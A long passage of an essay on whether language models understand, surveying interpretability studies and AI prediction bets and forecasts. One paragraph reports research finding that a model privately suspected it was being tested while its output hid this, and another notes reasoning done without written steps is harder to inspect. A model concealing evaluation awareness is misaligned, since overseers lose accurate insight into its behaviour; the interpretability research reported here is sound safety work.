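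They also reply that the network stores the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found why the linear probes had failed. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with labels that matched this distinction recovered the board almost perfectly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to several newer language models, and Beckmann and Queloz say these models learned strikingly similar representations of the board.

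### A network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 113 and reconstructed the whole method a network used. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 126 − 113 = 13.

The network soon memorised the training examples, getting every one right, but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

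Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To add a and b, it combined the two rotations using the standard trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gave each possible answer c a score that amounts to

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over a few different whole numbers k. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes every cosine equal to 1, the highest possible value. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers but give high scores to some distant ones, so the network adds several together and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

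The group confirmed this by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the trigonometric part to measure how well the network did from memory, then removed everything else to measure how well the trigonometric part did by itself. That part had been growing gradually while the network still scored poorly on unseen sums. The scores jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

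During training, then, the network changed from something like Chen and colleagues' LOOK-UP into something like their EQUATION. A test on unseen sums showed that it had stopped relying on memory, but not what it did instead. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work showing that networks can learn either of two algorithms for this task, "Clock" and "Pizza". Even a perfect score would not show which one a network had learned.

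### Larger models

Othello-GPT and the addition networks are tiny and learned only one task each, so they leave open whether anything similar happens in models trained on ordinary text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set that component's activation to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

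This is a cruder test than the one with Othello. It shows that the component can make the model talk about the bridge, but not exactly what the component does in normal use. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced individual answers in more detail. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, others computed its last digit as 5, and together they gave 95. Another study from that year, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found geometric structure behind a counting task. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracked how many characters it had written and used the count to determine when to start a new line.

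Also in 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the parts that matter for only a few, the model became much worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a text in the prompt. This is good evidence that such reasoning doesn't depend mainly on recited passages, though it could still depend on shortcuts that work for many inputs.

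Researchers can also translate activations directly into sentences. Gilestro cites 2026 work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose descriptions sometimes revealed that a model suspected it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. Changing activations based on the descriptions altered the model's behaviour as predicted. In November the company Goodfire argued that even single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also holds for those companies' models.

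### Patchy and competing mechanisms

Some of the same research supports the sceptics. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough when few squares were left. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues found that it tracked the board partly through many local rules, such as one that updated certain squares only when a player moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

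Chen and colleagues contrast Othello-GPT with a system that learned from records of taxi journeys. The taxi system predicted routes well, but its predictions taken together implied a map with impossible streets. Researchers inferred this map from the system's output, not its activations, so the system may have had a better internal map that it used badly. In either case, its score on routes was a poor guide to how well it had learned the city.

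A model can also contain a good mechanism and not use it reliably. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a part of the model followed the logical form correctly, but other parts that responded to whether the statements were plausible often outweighed it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model is using general principles or many shortcuts.

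### Fodor's argument

In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor of the University of Melbourne argues that adversarial tests and interpretability techniques show that language models lack robust competence in many tasks and often fail to learn representations that generalise.

His best example is a 2023 study by Honghua Zhang and colleagues, who trained BERT on logic problems. BERT did almost perfectly on new problems generated the same way as the training ones. On problems from the same range generated by a slightly different procedure, its accuracy fell, in the harder cases nearly to chance. The group found that BERT had been using statistical quirks in the training problems, which is strong evidence that it had not learned the rules of logic.

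But nearly all of Fodor's evidence, including this study, comes from changing the questions and observing the answers. He describes no probes of a model's activations and no traced mechanisms. Without such evidence, a wrong answer doesn't show which representation is missing. For example, Fodor cites models' mistakes about what other people believe. In a common variant of the test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn but is transparent, so the person in the story can see what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report a study in which many such errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what transparency implied, so the models had trouble with transparent bags more than with beliefs.

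Fodor also argues on theoretical grounds that nothing in the way models learn ensures that they find the structure of a problem instead of superficial regularities. He is right about that. The networks that learned modular addition did so only when training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. But they did find the structure, so his conclusion that models "consistently fail" to learn it is too strong. He also doubted that reasoning models would generalise much better than earlier ones. The gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months later count against that doubt, at least in mathematics.

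### How much researchers can see

Interpretability tools can mislead. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce components that look interpretable even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers who find a component that seems to represent a concept therefore need both a comparison with an untrained network and an intervention, as Li and colleagues used.

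In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

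Lindsey also says the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its methods by reading what it writes. Fodor had already cited a warning sign from one study, in which replacing useful written steps with meaningless filler lowered a model's accuracy only from 95% to 94%.

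Keller and Eisenmann write that methods for explaining language models still fall far short of accounting for everything the models do. Because researchers can explain only parts of a large model, they can show that it contains a certain mechanism but can hardly ever show that it doesn't. One well-established counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models rely *only* on surface statistics, and Othello-GPT is one. The more cautious claim that a large model relies *mostly* on shortcuts remains open, because deciding it would take something much closer to a complete account.

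### Criteria for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose criteria for understanding that researchers could check. They start from a common view in philosophy that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by the mechanism each would need.

| Kind of understanding | What researchers should find inside | Example |
|---|---|---|
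| Conceptual | A component that responds to one thing under many descriptions, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Connections between such components that record facts, and in some cases change as the facts change | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that gives the right answers to a whole class of problems | Addition by rotation |

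These are real tests, because a model can fail them. A network that had only memorised its sums would lack principled understanding, however well it scored on the training examples. But Beckmann and Queloz wrote the criteria after the experiments in the table were done, so the results can only illustrate the criteria, not count as successful predictions.

Someone can also reject their starting point. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of account. In the first, having the right inner model *is* understanding, while in the second, understanding is an ability and an inner model is only evidence of it. Searle would accept neither, because the rulebook in his Chinese room could include instructions for tracking an Othello board.

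Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also stands, but the Othello experiment weakens their claim that text alone carries too little information for a system to learn meaning. Othello-GPT recovered the board from move lists alone, so sequences of symbols can carry a great deal of information about the situation they describe. Bender and Koller could reply that the moves and rules completely determine an Othello board, whereas no text determines what a castaway means by "coconut". They could add that the researchers, not the network, connected its activations to a real board.

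### What each side said beforehand

Bender and Koller's 2020 tests all concerned a model's output, and they named no internal finding that would change their minds. The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper came closer by denying that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world, but it did not say how to recognise a world model. In 2026, Gilestro wrote that the sceptics would have been vindicated if researchers had looked inside and found only memorisation, but by then researchers had already found more than that.

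The researchers who looked for world models had not fully committed to accepting a negative result either. When linear probes failed to find the board, Li and colleagues tried a more flexible kind instead of concluding that the board wasn't there. This was reasonable, because a probe can fail even when the board is there, as later success with linear probes confirmed. But failures must count if successes do, so a success is weaker evidence if the researchers could have kept searching until they got one. The intervention was a much fairer test. If the network's moves had stayed the same or become random, that would have counted against the claim that it used a model of the board.

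Both sides could commit to a test of that kind on a large model. Researchers could give it new stories in which objects change hands, find its internal record of who has the keys, and change that record in a way they had specified in advance. A sceptic could agree to drop the claim that the model doesn't track the situation if, in nine stories out of ten, its answers to different questions, such as who can open the door and who will be locked out, all changed to match. An optimist could agree to become less confident if the answers all changed to match in fewer than half of the stories.

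## Bets and predictions made in advance, and what they do for credibility

A commitment in advance is a public statement, made before the evidence arrives, of what result would count for or against one's view. In arguments about AI, most of these commitments are dated predictions or bets. People who have said beforehand what a result would mean can't easily reinterpret it once they see it, and they lose money or reputation if they are wrong. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a successful prediction is also better evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

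### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without being designed to. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists. The first correctly predicts the result of an experiment from her theory. The second sees the result and adjusts her theory to match. The third runs the experiment in secret, adjusts her theory, and then publicly "predicts" the result. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated, but she gains by cheating only if predicting a result supports a theory better than accommodating it does. An AI company could do the same by testing a model privately and then announcing that it expects a high score.

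Some philosophers think a theory deserves no extra credit for predicting facts in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". A theory implies the same facts whether it was proposed before or after they were known. Keynes thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons make it credible.

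The philosopher Patrick Maher answered with an example about coins. Two people hand over the same list of 100 tosses. One wrote it before the coin was tossed at all, and the first 99 tosses have come out as listed. The other watched those 99 tosses, copied them down and guessed the last. Nearly everyone would trust the first person more about toss 100, although the lists are identical. Let r be the probability, before any tosses, that someone has a reliable way of foreseeing them. A guesser gets 99 right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, so after 99 correct calls the odds that this person has a reliable method are

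r / (1 − r) × 2⁹⁹

Even if the prior odds that a forecaster has a reliable method are one in a billion, 99 correct predictions, each with an even chance of being right by luck, raise those odds to about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1. Someone who copied down the 99 outcomes afterwards would have them all correct with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the copied list is no evidence of foresight. A correct prediction made in advance is therefore evidence about the person who made it, which is why it affects credibility.

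Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a different reason, which is that a theory can fit its data too well. All data contain some random error, and a theory that follows the errors as well as the real pattern will do badly on new data. This is overfitting. Their characters Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on part of it and then accurately predicted the rest, while Annie had all of it from the start. To compare two theories that anyone can inspect, one can use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

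estimated accuracy = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the theory. Extra parameters improve the fit, but each one lowers the score by one point. If outsiders can inspect both theories and know their scores, Hitchcock and Sober say it no longer matters who predicted what. If outsiders can't see how the theories were built, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

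Accommodation, or fitting a belief to data already in hand, is often harmless. Someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres can conclude that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide without having predicted the width. Likewise, a researcher can report that a model scored 80% on a test without having predicted the score. Explaining the score is riskier, because an explanation can be adjusted afterwards to fit the result. A sceptic may decide that chess and translation never required understanding, and an enthusiast may blame one failure on the prompt and another on the answer format. Each of these exceptions works like an extra parameter in an equation, but they can't be counted as parameters can. The practical check is whether the explanation correctly predicts the next result.

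Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that predicting also has a disadvantage, because a scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. Someone who collects the data first and then looks for a theory has no such motive. Anyone who bets on AI has the same motive as the scientist who predicts, so it matters who judges the result.

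### Yudkowsky's question to the panel

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a conference at which most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two answered, more tentatively than before. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Levesque proposed in 2011. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years by any technique.

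The panellist was right, though not by much. By October 2017 a new method had reached about 70%. The two years ran out around the start of 2019, and in February of that year GPT-2 set a record of about 71%. By November a model had reached 90%, so the prediction would have failed if the panellist had said three years.

Yudkowsky thought the silence was more important than the answers. He believed the panellists had been repeating what sober scientists were supposed to say, and had started thinking about what they themselves knew of the field only when he asked for something definite. He argued that if they knew enough to say what AI would be unable to do in ten years, they should already have had in mind several things it would be unable to do in two.

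He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers, which suggests that many had no settled view. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44 years, but those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave 121 years, even though the first would presumably make the second possible.

The panel could have replied that someone can doubt AI will soon do everything without knowing which small feat it will do next. Yudkowsky's own side uses a similar defence when it says the end point of AI development is easier to predict than the path. He distinguishes the two cases because he thinks people can sometimes foresee a technology's consequences but rarely its date, and the panel had made a claim about dates. The panel also had a practical reason for caution, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room. Yudkowsky jokes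 that if anyone had named something too easy, Hassabis would have had DeepMind do it.

### The bet about five pictures

When Scott Alexander and Marcus argued about GPT-3's answers in June 2022, Alexander had just made a bet with a reader who goes by Vitor. OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often mixed up which went with which. Alexander expected that to improve within months. Vitor thought the problem went to "the very heart of the issue", because getting such pictures right required an internal model of the world. He wrote that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and said he was willing to bet.

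*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
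- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Otherwise, Vitor would win $100. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could take their place.

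| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same pictures | 1 | Edwin Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

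Alexander announced victory in September 2022, based on pictures from Google's Imagen, in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Another Google model, Parti, had managed only two prompts within the limit but drew a third correctly in its eleventh picture. Readers objected to his generous marking of Imagen. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional labellers judge the same pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot barely looked like a farmer or seemed to be in a cathedral, and its ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

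Both sides had fixed the terms in advance, but the phrase "correct in every detail" still left room for interpretation. The person with $100 and a reputation at stake judged three scenes correct, while disinterested professionals judged only one correct. This is a small example of Dellsén's worry, and it could happen without anyone being dishonest.

Chen's strictness also caused complaints. Prediction market users had given a 62% chance that he would declare Alexander the winner by the end of 2023, and some were furious when he credited DALL-E 3 with only two prompts. In December 2024, Alexander counted three for Imagen 3, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its deadline. By then, little was still in dispute. Gwern hesitated only over the colour of the basketball, which he accepted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

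The terms were easier for Alexander to meet than they look. Suppose a model draws any of these scenes correctly 15% of the time. It has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting at least one correct picture in ten, and about a 94% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, so it would probably have won him the bet. ChatGPT 4o provided much stronger evidence of progress than the bet required, because it drew all five scenes correctly on its first try, which a model with 15% accuracy would do less than once in 10,000 attempts.

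Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Without consulting Vitor, Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' restrictions, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and apologised for it, then claimed victory again. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour towards a real person with money on the outcome, and apologised.

What Vitor should now believe depends on why he took the bet. The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that a successful prediction supports the reasons behind it as well as the theory. By the same logic, a failed prediction should count against both. Vitor expected failure because he thought such pictures required a world model that this kind of system lacked. After June 2025, he should have become less sure either that the pictures require a world model or that the systems lack one. He can still say that nobody has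 "truly" solved the problem, but he had accepted five prompts as a fair test of it.

### Marcus's objection

Alexander had long held that understanding is only very deep pattern-matching, and he thought the bet was one more case in which AI had done something that supposedly required "real understanding" by matching patterns better. He also reported that ChatGPT 4o didn't get everything right when he asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven carrying a key. He guessed that the model was in the position of a person who hears a long instruction once and has to keep it all in mind, though he admitted he couldn't prove this. The guess is at least testable, since if it is right, a model that draws one part at a time and rereads the instruction should succeed.

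In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole out of its parts. He accused Alexander of proving a modest claim and then celebrating a much bigger one. Within an hour, Marcus had found half a dozen failures. In one, he asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It never drew them all correctly in four tries. In the first image, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

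In June 2022 Marcus had already written that the general phenomenon mattered and particular strings did not, so he was not changing his standard after seeing the result. He says he stayed out of the bet because developers can train a model on any known set of prompts. But such training is a weak explanation of this result. Alexander pointed out that the model also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and Marcus himself reports one such success, on a prompt describing a scientist at a nightclub who holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it.

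The two sets of prompts also test different things. Alexander's prompts require the model to track who is holding or wearing what. Most of the errors Marcus describes involve objects with an unusual number of parts, where the model tended to produce the usual number. By mid-2025 the model had largely learned to handle the first kind of prompt but not the second. The phrase Marcus objected to, "mastered compositionality", was too strong, though Alexander's own failed prompt had already shown his readers this.

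Marcus then proposed a bet of his own, predicting that such failures would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027 because language models have built-in limits. As of December 2026, that is a little over a year away. Humanity's First Exam, the Google study of simple questions, provides some evidence about the prediction, because Marcus had also complained that ChatGPT 4o misread its own pictures. The best model of late 2026 got 2.2% of the exam's questions wrong on a single try. At that rate, someone asking questions of the same difficulty would need about 270 to find six failures. Most of the errors involved pictures, so a critic who asked only about pictures would need fewer questions, and one who knew the model's weaknesses would need fewer still. Models therefore still misread pictures, but these errors seem to be getting rarer. The exam doesn't ask models to draw, so it doesn't test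 the main part of the prediction.

"Easy to find" also needs a definition, since any system will fail if the scene is complicated enough. Someone outside the dispute could write 50 new scenes with at most five characters each, some with unusual parts. The two sides could agree to call counterexamples still easy to find if the best model gets more than ten wrong on the first try.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

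On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a much broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, taken from lists Marcus had published earlier as criteria for general intelligence. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

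They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds, and a short calculation shows why. If p is the probability that AI will do eight of the tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Brundage's offer suggests that he was at least that confident. For Marcus, the bet is a good one at any probability below 91%. He could have thought that Brundage would probably win and still have been right to accept.

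Both have also promised to give away their stakes whoever wins, and the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. Losing therefore won't leave either of them poorer than winning would, and the main consequence of being wrong is public embarrassment.

Unlike Alexander and Vitor, Marcus and Brundage said what a win would mean. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but did not say how they would interpret a score of seven.

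The judges will decide after the deadline, so the table gives only a provisional view of each task.

| Task | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film and explain its plot and characters | Open |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably close |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality with nothing invented | Disputed, because models still invent facts |
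| Master almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partial, since models finish some games but slowly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Disputed, for the same reason as obituaries |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partial, since models handle long tasks but not without errors |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books almost unaided | Apparently far off |
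| Write Oscar-standard screenplays almost unaided | Apparently far off |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-standard discoveries almost unaided | Arguable, after AI's solutions of famous problems in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably closest |

At the end of 2025, Jessica Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the ten tasks (*2025 in AI predictions*). In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, from September 2026, Marcus wrote that machines still make things up, and he named Pulitzer-standard writing as something only the smartest people can do. Marcus is a party to the bet, but Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who expects faster progress than he does, supported his view on writing when she called the writing of AI agents poor in August 2026.

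The tasks range from things an ordinary adult can do to things only a few people can do, and Marcus and Brundage put four of them in the hardest group. Even if AI does all the other tasks, Brundage can win only if it also does at least two of those four. Mathematics gives him his best chance. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The mathematical advances of 2026 make Brundage's position look better than it did at the start of the year, but Marcus still seems more likely to win.

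The outcome will depend heavily on the judges. A task can count as done even if nobody has done it, so they have to decide whether it is technically feasible within the modest budget the two men set, about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of work per task. They must also decide whether a book deserves a Pulitzer or a theorem counts as a paradigm shift, which is much harder than checking an observable fact such as an object's color.

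The two men have already made one of the tests more exact. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task of converting "arbitrary" proofs, they limited it to proofs that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, or close to them. An AI passes if it converts all the proofs in a sample of 20 papers from different fields. They announced the change openly and long before anyone knew the result, so nobody can reasonably accuse either of them of moving the goalposts.

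### Marcus's predictions for 2025

The day after the bet, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, sorted by how confident he was. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. The most important ones held up. General AI did not arrive in 2025, and no system did more than four of the ten tasks, as Taylor agreed. He also predicted that AI agents would get endless publicity without becoming reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, reports that OpenAI's agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But Newport treats programming, which is not a very narrow use, as an exception.

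Many of the other predictions were easy. Marcus was highly confident that copyright lawsuits would continue and that models would go on inventing facts, but most optimists would have said the same. Such successes are weak evidence because their likelihood ratios are close to 1. If Marcus gave a prediction 99% and an optimist gave it 90%, its success favours Marcus by a factor of only 1.1. Sixteen such successes would favour him by a factor of 4.6 even if they were independent, which these weren't. If he gave 95% to "no AI smarter than any single human in 2025" and Elon Musk, who publicly thought such an AI probable, gave it 40%, that success favours Marcus over Musk by a factor of 2.4. Two like it would count for more than all sixteen easy ones.

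His total also leaves out his less confident predictions. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October. Marcus can say that he only called a fall possible, but then he should get no credit if a prediction worded like that comes true.

Forecasters' other judgements are easier to trust when they mark their own predictions strictly. The annual *State of AI Report* gave its previous year's predictions five out of ten, although, according to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, it could have got away with claiming seven.

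### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra attached a probability to every prediction, which neither bet does. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored the predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

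| Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
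| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top mathematics or computer science venue | Arguable |

Mathematics exceeded her expectations the most, as several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The games also bear on Marcus and Brundage's fourth task, mastering almost any new game within hours. Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is impressive but far short of that standard. In a project on Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

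Probability forecasts can be scored even when some unlikely events happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the year had ended in August, with the visual novel counted as done and the party and the video as not done. Cotra would then score 0.16 if the mathematics paper also counted as not done, and 0.22 if it counted as done. Her readers told her that AI could do the mathematics but not explain it well enough to write the paper, and she called the prediction ambiguous and beaten "in spirit". Whether she scores clearly better or only slightly better than always saying 50% therefore depends on how this one prediction is judged, even though AI's abilities are the same either way.

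The wording of one forecast also changed between the two posts. In January Cotra's threshold was a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 comparable to a top player's. In August she described it as the win rate of a top player after 50 hours of play, which is presumably easier to match. The verdict was the same under both wordings, but the change shows why a forecaster should copy out the original text of a forecast before scoring it.

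Cotra had also published the errors in her forecasts for 2025, which were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She predicted that the leading companies would be earning $17 billion a year by December, but the figure was $30.5 billion. Her errors went in both directions, so they don't suggest that she simply favours one side.

In her August post, she left open how a fast year should change her larger forecasts, such as the 10% chance she had given in January that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026. She didn't think she should automatically raise it, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which are also unusually easy for AI. That is a good reason to update less, and it applies to almost every bet about AI, because people can only bet on what they can specify. Doing well on such tasks may exaggerate how close AI is to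 doing work such as planning a wedding, where much of the difficulty is finding out what people want. It would have been even better if she had said in January how much a fast year would change her larger forecasts.

### Choosing and refusing bets

People choose which of their beliefs to bet on, so a careful person can build an excellent record by taking only safe bets. Asking several people the same questions, chosen by someone else, is therefore more informative than comparing records they put together themselves. Yudkowsky's question to the panel partly has this advantage, because he asked for the *least* impressive feat. A panellist could have made a safe bet by naming something absurdly hard, but everyone would have noticed that it was too easy a bet.

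Refusing to bet is harder to interpret. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Each time, Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars and got no answer. Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts, because a million dollars means little to someone so rich, and he may ignore most strangers who propose bets. The two-year delay in his predicted date is better evidence against the forecasts than his silence is.

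Other refusals have good explanations. In 2022, Alexander declined Marcus's bet about GPT-4 because he expected the same result as Marcus. Marcus stayed out of the bet about the five pictures because he thought either result would show little about compositionality. Both gave a reason that other people can assess, which is about as useful as a bet. Some people disapprove of gambling or can't afford to lose.

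The usual kind of bet makes little sense for people who expect AI to change the world completely within a few years. If they are right, the winnings may arrive when money has lost its value or nobody is alive to spend it. A reader who offered to bet Cotra up to $10,000 against short timelines recognised part of this problem. He asked for terms that each of them would consider good, given that they could invest the money instead and that she could take out a loan. One solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start and the other person to pay back a larger sum if the world is still much the same at the deadline, although the sceptic then has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay.

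## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test named in advance

People also name tests without betting on them. Several had used the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as an example of a problem that only a formidable AI could solve, or that no AI would solve soon. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. Anyone can now compare how these people reacted to the announcement with what they had said before it.

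### What the hypothesis says and how people checked the proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, which Aaronson (2026) gives in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, one pretends that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. The number of primes up to n should then be about

∫₂ⁿ dx / ln x

and the hypothesis says that the true number never differs from this by much more than √n. Up to one million, the formula gives about 78,627 primes, and there are actually 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √1,000,000, which is 1,000.

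Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The inputs that give zero are called the function's zeros. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* compares these zeros to musical notes that together describe the irregularities in the primes. The real part of each zero determines how loud its note is. Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood zeros, the real part is always exactly ½, which would make all the notes equally loud.

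Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had, by chance, posted four questions about such proofs eight days earlier: Does the formal statement match the real problem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

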